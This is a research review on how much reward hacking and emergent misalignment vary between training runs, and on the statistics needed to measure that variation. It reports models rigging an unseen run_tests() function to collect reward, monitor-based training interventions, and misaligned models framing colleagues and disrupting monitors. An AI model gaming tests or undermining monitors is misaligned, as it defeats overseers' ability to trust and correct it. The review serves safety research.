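Task scores don't show how an agent earned its reward. Deng and colleagues tracked reward hacking through 325 reinforcement learning runs in *SimHack*, published in October 2026. The runs used 33 recipes to train language models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights on programming problems. In most recipes, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer but never shows that function, so the model can write its own version that accepts any answer. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own, so hacking earns the same reward as solving the problem.

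Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. A rollout with a rigged run_tests() counts as a hack even if the program also passes the real tests.

### How much onset varies

Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes. They split each recipe's runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average.

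These errors give a rough estimate of how much onset varies between runs of one recipe. If onsets are normally distributed, the medians of two groups of five differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, so dividing the error by 0.6 gives the standard deviation as a share of the median. The table also shows the error of the simulator *SimHack* is named after.

| Recipe | Error from five real runs | Error from the simulator | Estimated standard deviation of onset |
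|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| Random prompt order, version 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% | 28% |
| Random prompt order, version 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% | 46% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 27.4% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 44.5% | 18.1% | 74% |
| Easiest prompts first | 8.8% | 9.5% | 15% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 40.3% | 19.3% | 67% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% | 37% |

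If a recipe's median onset is step 100 and the standard deviation is 45%, its runs would often start hacking before step 60 or after step 140. The estimates for single recipes are uncertain because each is based on ten runs.

The zeros for the low learning rate probably mean that none of the ten runs reached the threshold. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs, although we know only that onset would have come later. Leaving out the low-learning-rate recipe raises the average error to 26.9% for five real runs and from 11.3% to 12.9% for the simulator. Statisticians call runs whose onset had not occurred by the last step censored. Where only some runs are censored, recording the last step as the onset understates the spread. It also removes the latest onsets, so the data can't show whether the distribution has a heavy upper tail. Survival analysis avoids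 the problem by recording only that onset had not yet occurred in the censored runs.

The hacking rate before training predicts onset poorly. Deng and colleagues show that a model that hacks more often at first can take much longer to reach the threshold, though they give no correlation. The training recipe also affects onset. Sampling more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier, and putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Four prompt orders that the researchers designed and then selected with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, which is more than the estimated standard deviation between runs of any one recipe.

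Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, which together cost less than three runs of the larger one. The simulator's average error was 11.3%, which is about as low as this test allows, because the median of only five real runs is unreliable and even a perfect forecast would differ from it.

### How sampling luck becomes a lasting difference

The simulator doesn't model the network's weights. For each prompt it tracks the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It stores the first two as log-odds relative to "anything else", and Δ records how far training has moved them from their starting values. Each simulated step works as follows:

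1. Draw rollouts for the step's prompts from the current probabilities.
2. Score each rollout by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for its prompt.
3. Multiply each score by learned numbers that belong to that prompt and outcome, and average the results over the batch.
4. Turn the averages into a multiplier *A* and a shift *b* for every prompt, including those outside the batch. This lets a hack on one problem make hacking more likely on others.
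5. Update Δ and convert the new log-odds back into probabilities.

Apart from some smoothing over recent steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

where η is the learning rate, and the multiplication applies separately to each prompt and outcome. Hodgkinson and Mahoney's one-weight example has the same form, with a random multiplier and a random kick. Here both depend on which rollouts the model happened to produce. Probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, however, so luck mainly changes when hacking takes over.

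The scoring in step 2 makes some lucky hacks count far more than others. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem, all of which compile. If one is a hack and the other 15 fail, the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the same hack scores only 0.9. A hack is therefore reinforced over four times as strongly on a problem the model can't yet solve. This fits Deng and colleagues' suggestion that hacking starts early when easy problems come first because the hard problems are then grouped together later in training, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

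Once hacking starts to spread, a run with an early lead keeps it. In a 2025 experiment with the same loophole and the same larger model, 0.09% of answers before training hacked the reward or tried to, and hacking took over after 80 to 100 steps. That requires the odds of hacking to double eight to ten times, or about once every ten steps. If lucky samples double one run's odds early, that run stays about ten steps ahead of the others.

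How much an evaluator sees runs differ then depends on when training stops. At the step where a typical run hacks half the time, a run ten steps ahead hacks 67% of the time and a run ten steps behind hacks 33% of the time. For runs thirty steps ahead or behind, the rates are 89% and 11%. A hundred steps later, all of these runs hack nearly always. This path dependence is weaker than that of a Pólya urn, where chance in the early draws determines the final share of each colour.

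### Interventions that work in some runs

The 2025 experiment compared methods of preventing reward hacking, with three seeds for each. Most of these methods used a monitor that flags suspected hacks during training. The penalty method subtracted 3 from the reward of a flagged rollout, and the screening method removed the rollout from the update. The monitors included a perfect one, versions of it with some labels deliberately flipped, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and another language model used as a judge.

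| Intervention | Runs that hacked, out of three |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | 0 |
| Penalty, 90% accurate monitor | 1 |
| Penalty, probe | 0 |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0 |
| Screening, probe | 1 |
| Screening, language model judge | 2 |

Running only one seed could have reversed the conclusion for three of these interventions. The penalty with the 90% accurate monitor and screening with the probe each had a one-in-three chance of appearing to fail, although most of their runs showed no hacking. Screening with the judge had a one-in-three chance of appearing to work.

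Most runs either didn't hack or ended with a hacking rate between 40% and 60%. Runs with the 90% accurate monitor averaged 15%, probably because one run ended near 45% and two ended near zero.

Even three seeds are too few for the finer comparisons. With a penalty, the probe had no hacked runs and the monitor had one, although the probe was about 80% accurate during training and the monitor 90%. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting precursors of hacking, but a difference of one run in three could easily be due to chance. They also reported that four of 15 screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one of 15 penalty runs. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Their significance tests compared problems after averaging over seeds, so a small p-value applies to the three trained models, not to the training method in general.

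With the 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in only one of three runs, although the incentive was the same in all three. A flagged hack earned 0.5 and an unflagged one 3.5, so hacking earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while a wrong answer earned at most 0.5. In the run where the model learned to hack, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, which briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the overall average.

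*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses the share of seeds that hack as one of its main measures, and trains long enough for any hacking to develop fully, which reduces censoring. It counts a model as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers or accuracy falls below half its starting level. On hard problems, hacks can outnumber correct answers long before they make up half of all rollouts, so its onsets aren't directly comparable with those in *SimHack*.

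The results of inoculation prompting varied especially widely between runs in the 2025 experiment. This method tells the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable, then removes the instruction afterwards in the hope that the model will stop exploiting it. In some runs the model then hacked rarely, while in others it had learned the behaviour almost completely.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a related approach that adds specially written documents to an earlier stage of training to try to confine misbehaviour learned later to certain prompts. After reinforcement learning on a single task, one set of documents kept misalignment near its minimum in every seed. With each of the other sets, and with inoculation prompting, misalignment spread beyond the intended prompts in at least one seed. The onset also "varies widely across seeds", and the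 averaged curves hide this variation.

### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's training environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in 2026 with openly available models. The models quite reliably learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent.

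In one version, the team first trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to hack in both seeds, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the OLMo models misbehaved, on average across six tests and on two of those tests individually.

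| Model and seed | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages agree closely between seeds, partly because differences on separate tests cancel. For each model, the seed that framed a colleague more often was the one that disrupted the monitor less often. If each rate comes from about 100 answers, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the gap between the 7B seeds' rates of framing a colleague (65% and 39%) is almost four standard errors, while the other gaps could be sampling noise. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

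Later in 2026, another group trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a more varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack, and some of this behaviour carried over to new environments, but they showed almost no misalignment on the tests that Anthropic had used.

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. The results hardly conflict on GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both groups trained. The institute's team saw little increase in misalignment when it described the hacks in the prompt, and a decrease when it combined the prompt with the synthetic documents. It saw the clearest increases in the OLMo models, which the later group didn't train. However, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 both became misaligned when the later group used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

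The training environments also differed. The institute's models needed only three hacks, each usable on every problem, while the later group's environments required many. The later group suggests that this variety may have taught its models separate tricks instead of a general disposition. The later group also told its models nothing about the hacks in advance. Synthetic documents could lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character, but the institute's team and Anthropic both found some misalignment without them.

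Luck with seeds is a less likely explanation for the whole gap, because the two seeds of each OLMo model had similar averages. It can't be ruled out for the later result, because if a recipe produced a misaligned model half the time, a pair of runs would include no misaligned model a quarter of the time. The comparison changes the model, the environments and the preparation together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require training the same models in both sets of environments with several seeds each.

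### Effects that differ between seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of each model to write insecure code and another to write secure code, with two seeds for nearly every model. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and a language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure copy's average rating minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means that insecure code made the model less aligned.

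Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect in both seeds, and three showed one in a single seed. The table gives four examples, with p-values in brackets.

| Model | Effect, seed 1 | Effect, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (< 0.001) | +4.42 (< 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (< 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |

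A significant result in one seed and not the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's two effects differ by 0.95, with a standard error of about 1.4 inferred from the p-values, so both seeds could have the same true effect. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance in its first seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein classify Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as showing no emergent misalignment, but the effects from its two seeds differ more clearly, by 0.70 or about 2.8 standard errors. Someone who saw only the second seed's result might conclude that insecure code makes this model slightly safer. But among 11 models with two seeds, one gap this large could still arise by chance.

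The timing of misalignment varied too. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 in one seed and step 12 in the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 in both seeds. The method can also pick a checkpoint that is too late, because a small loss of alignment may not be statistically significant.

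Some apparent differences between runs are only measurement noise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used supervised fine-tuning, training a model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the advice equally well but were better aligned, which would suggest that training can settle into different solutions. The largest difference in alignment between such runs was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the error on the training data fell. This is evidence against strong path dependence in this setting, but they did not vary the seed, and they ran this test on only one model and dataset.

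Reinforcement learning can also produce effects in opposite directions. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They then tested whether its decisions depended on its written reasoning, which people may rely on to oversee the model. They counted how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how many changed when they replaced all of it with neutral text. If the content of the reasoning matters, neutral text should change more decisions than cutting. Before reinforcement learning, neutral text changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

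They then trained three seeds with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with an added reward for depending on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 points | −7.0 points | +11.0 points |
| Added reward for dependence | +8.0 points | +11.0 points | +6.3 points |

All six gaps are statistically significant, including the negative one, but each test covers only one trained model, and the differences between models are real. The average gap is 5.6 points larger with the added reward, but the standard error across runs is about 5.5 points, so there is no good evidence that the reward worked. If Mendi and Bent had trained only one model per reward, six of the nine possible pairs would have favoured the added reward, two would have favoured the simpler one and one would have been a tie. A safety case that relies on reading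 a model's reasoning requires the model's dependence on that reasoning to be stable, although such dependence is not itself unsafe behaviour.

### Why behaviour might vary more than capability

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) most directly compares how much ability and admission of failure vary between runs. Repeated reinforcement learning runs that rewarded only the outcome reached similar ability on the task, but differed widely in whether the models admitted failure. Part of this difference in spread can be sampling noise, because admission can only be measured on the tasks a model fails, which leaves fewer attempts to measure. A fair comparison has to remove sampling noise from both spreads.

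Capability can also vary more than other behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two of the three fine-tuned models scored about 76 on average and the third scored 68.7. All three always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers without the requested final line varied widely and changed with accuracy. Presumably every training example showed the model which language to use, which would explain why the models always reasoned in Greek.

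Behaviour may vary between runs because the reward doesn't determine it. If a model earns the same reward whether or not it admits a failure, nothing in training pushes different runs towards the same habit. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* supports this explanation with an experiment on anchoring, which adds pressure to preserve existing behaviour. Anchoring made admissions of failure more consistent between runs, although its effect on their average rate and on capability depended on the setting.

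This explanation fits reward hacking less well, because the reward does favour hacking over failure. Without an intervention, every run in the 2025 experiment learned to hack. These runs differed mainly in when they learned to hack, which depends on sampling the exploit and then reinforcing it.

How long a model takes to find an exploit depends on how rare it is. At the starting rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains a hack or an attempted one about once every five steps. Hacking becomes dominant only after 80 to 100 steps, so most of the variation in onset must come from what happens after the exploit is found. If the exploit were 100 times rarer, only about 37% of 200-step runs would ever sample it. Some runs would then hack while the rest never sampled the exploit, even though the incentive was the same in all of them.

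The scoring method can make rare discoveries more important. Some algorithms score each rollout against the average for its group, which is the set of rollouts for the same prompt, so they learn nothing from a prompt when all its rollouts earn the same reward. In the original setup of Mendi and Bent, this happened in about 15 of every 16 groups. With so few groups contributing, a single unusual rollout can supply much of what the model learns in a step.

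Showing the model the exploit before training could help separate the two explanations. If runs vary because they discover the exploit at different times, they should then start hacking at more similar times, but knowing the exploit should do little to reduce variation in behaviour that the reward ignores. In the UK team's experiments, which are only suggestive here, the GPT-OSS models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks but not when they had only read about them in synthetic documents. The team ran two seeds per model, which is too few to tell whether the spread in start times also changed.

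## Why small seed counts and standard confidence intervals fail

Most of the safety experiments described so far used two or three seeds per recipe. The habit comes from reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots, where computing costs limited the number of seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five or fewer runs became common once researchers began testing agents on the full set of Atari games. Five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of graphics processor time.

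### The convention and its critics

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that results from five runs can be misleading. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were far apart. The difference was significant (p = 0.0016) under a t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the gap that chance would usually produce. If the groups had been labelled as two different algorithms, one would have seemed better than the other.

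A single split doesn't show how often this happens. Even a perfect test at the 5% level finds a difference between identical algorithms one time in twenty. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over all of training instead of running it once on the final scores.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests give a false alarm, meaning a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. In their opening example, two such groups of five seeds each differ with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave false alarms only slightly more than 5% of the time. Its main weakness at five runs is that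 it misses real differences.

Many safety studies still use only one training run per condition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, with one run per combination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. They argue that the shared seed rules out training randomness as the cause of any difference between the two.

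Sharing a seed removes the noise from a comparison of two runs only if both runs respond to the seed in the same way. If their results each have standard deviation σ and have correlation *r*, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*), so sharing a seed removes all the noise when *r* is 1 and none when *r* is 0. In the robot-control experiments of Bjorck and colleagues, runs that shared their starting weights and first experience ended with almost uncorrelated scores. Fine-tuning may preserve more of the correlation, but we can't tell how much from one run of each kind. The largest effects that Domingues and colleagues found are still unlikely to be noise, since the controls hardly became misaligned. Small differences between individual models or datasets are much less certain.

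*DACE* (2026) trains a model to resist harmful requests by pitting it against an attacker that learns alongside it. The paper reports three training seeds for one of its three models and single runs for the others. On the model with three seeds, the main safety gains over an older method were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. Small differences in how well the models followed harmless instructions were within that spread, and the paper treats them as noise.

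### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose two recipes differ by Δ on average, and the results of each vary between runs with standard deviation σ. With *n* runs of each recipe, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A test at significance level α detects a difference when the observed gap exceeds *z*_(α/2) standard errors, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. (Here α is the significance level, not the tail index.) To pass that threshold with probability 1 − β, the true difference must lie another *z*_β standard errors beyond it, which is 0.84 for 80% power. Setting Δ equal to the sum and solving for *n* gives

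$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. After checking earlier findings against this standard, Verma had to drop the finding that training with weights compressed to 4 bits gave the same quality as training at the usual precision, because it rested on one seed.

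*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) simulates the power of Welch's test for normally distributed results. The second column below comes from the formula and the others from the paper's simulations.

| True difference | Runs per recipe for 80% power | Power with 3 runs | Power with 5 runs | Power with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
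| 0.5σ | 63 | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 1σ | 16 | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| 2σ | 4 | 37% | 77% | 99% |

With three runs, the test detects a difference of half a standard deviation only about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate expected of a test at the 5% level. The last row also shows that the formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when *n* is small. It treats σ as known, so it returns four runs where even five give less than 80% power.

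In practice σ is an estimate, and often a poor one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates the standard deviation of its model's average score at 4.4 points, using three seeds. If that estimate is right, confirming the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power takes 11 runs per recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40. But an estimate of 4.4 from three seeds is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that range, the number of runs per recipe needed to confirm the 6.3-point effect varies from 3 to about 400.

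Underestimates of the standard deviation σ are more tempting than overestimates, because they make an experiment seem to need fewer runs. In a 2018 example, Colas and colleagues suppose that a five-run pilot study underestimates σ by 40%, which they consider a large but realistic error. A researcher trying to detect a difference of 0.9σ would then plan 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed.

### When a few runs are enough

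Researchers who use few seeds often argue that large effects need few runs. Simulations by Colas and colleagues support this. Their 2019 paper recommends 5 to 10 runs per algorithm for an effect of two standard deviations, about 20 for one standard deviation and about 100 for half a standard deviation. Statistical power barely changed when they replaced the normal distribution with a skewed one or with two equally common clusters.

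For example, *CARE* (2026) tested a method that revises the scoring criteria during training. It trained one model with three seeds and compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4.1. Between steps 100 and 300, the model's win rate rose from 24% to 45% in every run. Chance differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain a 21-point gain that appears three times.

But the same three runs are a poor basis for a precise interval. All three finished at exactly 45.0%, so their standard deviation is zero and the usual confidence interval has no width. The main run, which the paper reports separately, reached 47%.

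Whether an effect is large depends on σ, which must be the spread between runs of the metric in question. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three seeds of one recipe for a small Turkish language model scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the project's last 14 checkpoints, which came from many recipes and scored between 75 and 82. On a test of the model's identity, the three seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times. A 5-point gain in helpfulness would be a small effect here but a huge one for *CARE*.

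The expected effect size should also come from a source other than the data being tested. With five runs per recipe, two means must differ by about 1.5σ to be significant at the 5% level, if the sample standard deviations are close to σ. A true difference of 1σ is therefore significant only in experiments that overestimate it by about half or more. If researchers use that estimate to plan the next study, they will use too few runs.

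Finally, the reply applies to averages, not to the share of bad runs. Three runs of each recipe could show that a training method cut the average rate of reward hacking from 90% to 5%. They could not show whether every run now hacks 5% of the time, or one run in ten hacks half the time and the rest never do.

### Rare bad runs

With five runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for a mean, the t-interval, extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the sample mean. With three runs it extends 4.30 standard errors, the value that *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses for its three-seed intervals. These intervals contain the true mean exactly 95% of the time if the results are normally distributed.

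In the recipe where 10% of runs misbehave at a rate of 0.5 and the rest never do, the true mean is 0.05. Five seeds include no bad run with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case every result is 0, so the sample standard deviation *s* is 0 and the interval is the single point 0, which misses the true mean. Coverage therefore can't exceed 41%, however many rollouts the evaluator samples from each model.

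| Runs | Chance that all show zero | Coverage of the nominal 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 30 | 4% | 96% |

Nearly all the intervals that miss the true mean are too low, which is the worse error for a safety evaluation because it understates the risk. The intervals that do cover the true mean are not very useful either. If one of five runs is bad, the interval goes from −0.18 to 0.38, which includes impossible negative rates and almost all the rates an evaluator would want to rule out.

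The table assumes that good runs misbehave at a rate of exactly 0. If they misbehaved at slightly different rates near 0.001, the interval from five good runs would have some width, but it would still lie far below the true mean. A larger multiplier wouldn't fix this, because *s* is calculated only from the good runs.

### Averages with infinite variance

Infinite variance matters only for quantities without an upper limit, such as the money an agent loses or the number of files it wrongly deletes. When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the largest of *n* values grows roughly as *n*^(1/α) and dominates the error of the sum, so the error of the mean shrinks as *n*^(1/α − 1).

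With α = 1.5, the error shrinks as *n*^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs instead of four. An evaluator with five runs would need 40. With α = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times as many runs.

The t-interval can also be too low. Suppose an agent's losses follow a pure power law with α = 1.5 above a minimum of 1. The mean loss is 3, but 81% of runs fall below it, and in 34% of five-run samples all five do. Such a sample has a low mean and a small *s*. Losses have extremes on one side only, which makes the problem more serious than it would be if extremes were equally likely in both directions. In that case, an outlier that shifts the mean also widens the interval.

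A practical limit, such as a maximum number of actions per rollout, makes the variance finite. But if runs rarely reach the limit, the average of a few runs behaves much as it would with no limit.

There is little evidence that this happens to behavioural metrics. Researchers did not fit a tail index to one in any of the experiments described so far. Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent's scores on the Atari games Bank Heist and Frostbite as heavy-tailed, but they judged this from histograms of 100 runs, which can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal. There is better evidence that rare bad runs make small samples unreliable.

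### Counting rollouts or checkpoints as runs

Counting rollouts as independent observations of the recipe makes the confidence interval far too narrow. In the earlier example of a recipe whose models misbehave 20% of the time on average, three runs with 1,000 rollouts each had a standard error of 5.8 points. Treating the rollouts as 3,000 independent observations gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/3,000), or 0.7 points. If the rates are roughly normal across runs, the resulting 95% interval covers the recipe's true average only about 19% of the time.

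Collecting more rollouts lowers coverage further, to about 6% with 10,000 rollouts per run, because the interval keeps shrinking around the average of the same three models.

"Seed" can also refer to the seed for the random sampling used to generate a trained model's answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied this kind of seed, along with temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At temperature 0, models switched between refusing and complying on an average of 7.8% of harmful prompts, and at temperature 1 on 19.4%, so testing each prompt only once can be unreliable. But an evaluator who samples a model with five such seeds still has only one training run.

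*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* uses separate terms to avoid the ambiguity. A "retraining seed" defines a complete run, including the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts. A "continuation key" changes only the sampling after a restart from a saved training state. Runs that differ only in their continuation keys have the same history up to the restart, so comparing them can't reveal differences that arise earlier in training. When measuring variation between runs, the paper treats only complete retraining runs as independent.

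Checkpoints from one run cause the same problem. Twenty neighbouring checkpoints have an effective sample size below 20 if their results are positively correlated, and far below 20 if the run has long memory. Even twenty independent checkpoints would show only how the metric fluctuates around the level this run has reached. Verma therefore warns against using the spread between checkpoints, or between prompts, as σ in the power formula.

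### Runs that share a starting model

Reinforcement learning runs on language models usually share a starting model, which may happen to be unusually easy or hard to corrupt. Suppose σ_S² is the variance that the starting model contributes and σ_R² is the variance between runs from the same start. With *S* starting models and *R* runs from each,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{S\,R}$$

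If *S* is 1, the standard error is at least σ_S, however many seeds are used. The spread between runs reflects only σ_R, because all the runs share the same shift. For example, if σ_S and σ_R are both 5 points and all results are normally distributed, the t-interval from five runs covers the average over starting models about 68% of the time. With 100 runs, coverage falls to 16%.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A company that will always start from the same model can treat that model as part of the training recipe and ignore σ_S, but someone who claims that a training method prevents reward hacking in language models in general can't ignore it.

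There is little evidence on the size of σ_S for safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues note that earlier collections of models trained from different seeds included none trained to refuse harmful requests. They also cite research finding that language models' cognitive biases depend more on the starting model than on the fine-tuning data. If the same is true of unsafe behaviour, many seeds from one starting model could give similar results and still be unrepresentative.

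Domingues and colleagues spread eight runs on a dataset across eight starting models, which gives a squared standard error of (σ_S² + σ_R²)/8 for the dataset's average effect. Eight seeds of a single model would give σ_S² + σ_R²/8, which is larger unless σ_S is zero. Their results are better evidence about a dataset's average effect than about any one model, because one run per model can't separate the model's effect from the seed's. Even the average needs some care, because the researchers chose the eight models rather than sampling them at random.

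### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The analyst draws *n* results at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. The method relies on the sample resembling the distribution it came from, but a handful of runs often doesn't.

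With three runs, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval extends from the lowest result to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three results from three with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest result every time. Its probability is 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. The same holds for the highest result. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If the distribution is symmetric, this happens a quarter of the time, so coverage is 75%.

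Rare bad runs reduce it further. Resampling five zeros gives only zeros, so in the earlier example the bootstrap interval is also the single point 0 in 59% of experiments.

To check coverage on real agents, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, a version of the Rainbow algorithm designed to learn from little data, 200 times on each of 26 Atari games. They treated the results of all 200 runs as the truth, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, calculated a bootstrap interval from each and counted how many intervals contained the true value. For the mean score on a single game, they concluded that coverage close to 95% needs at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games it was still too low at 30.

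*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends combining results across the 26 Atari games. Its stratified bootstrap resamples each game's runs separately and calculates one summary score for all the games, so three runs per game supply 78 results. Confidence intervals for the summary score were reliable from about ten runs per game, but still too narrow with three. An evaluator with one behavioural metric and three models has only three results to resample, so can't get even this partial improvement. Adding more prompts doesn't help in the same way, because all the answers come from the same three models, whereas each Atari game had its own separately trained agents.

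Narrow intervals also produce false discoveries. In 2018, Colas and colleagues compared random groups of five drawn from 42 runs of one algorithm. Using the bootstrap, they found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. They advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 they raised the minimum to 50.

In another comparison from 2018, with five runs of each of two versions of an algorithm, the bootstrap detected a difference and Welch's test did not (p = 0.1). With ten runs of each, both tests detected it. A test that gives more false alarms will also detect more real differences, so this result doesn't show that the bootstrap is reliable.

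Rank tests don't solve the problem either. With three runs per recipe, there are only 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 and the test can never reach significance at the 5% level. Adding runs can also increase the rate of false positives, as Colas and colleagues found in 2019 when they compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one.

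### Picking the best checkpoint or seed

The calculations so far assume that researchers report every run. Henderson and colleagues noted that some papers had averaged only their best few runs. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16σ above the true mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above it. If researchers compare one method's best run with its rival's average, the method can appear to win by more than a standard deviation even if it has no effect.

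Picking the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an algorithm for learning from images, were the highest of ten evaluations made during training. CURL appeared to be better than DER, but when they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL. Their other results also favoured DER. The published scores for another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this using DER with a dummy setting that changed nothing, and the selection alone produced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

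Small test sets make the bias worse. Verma picked a checkpoint of a search agent using about 36 questions from each of two sets. The checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on those questions, but 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each set. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points. If an evaluator compares five equally good checkpoints on separate draws of 36 questions, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. Some of the drop could also be ordinary sampling error, since one pair of scores can't separate that from selection bias.

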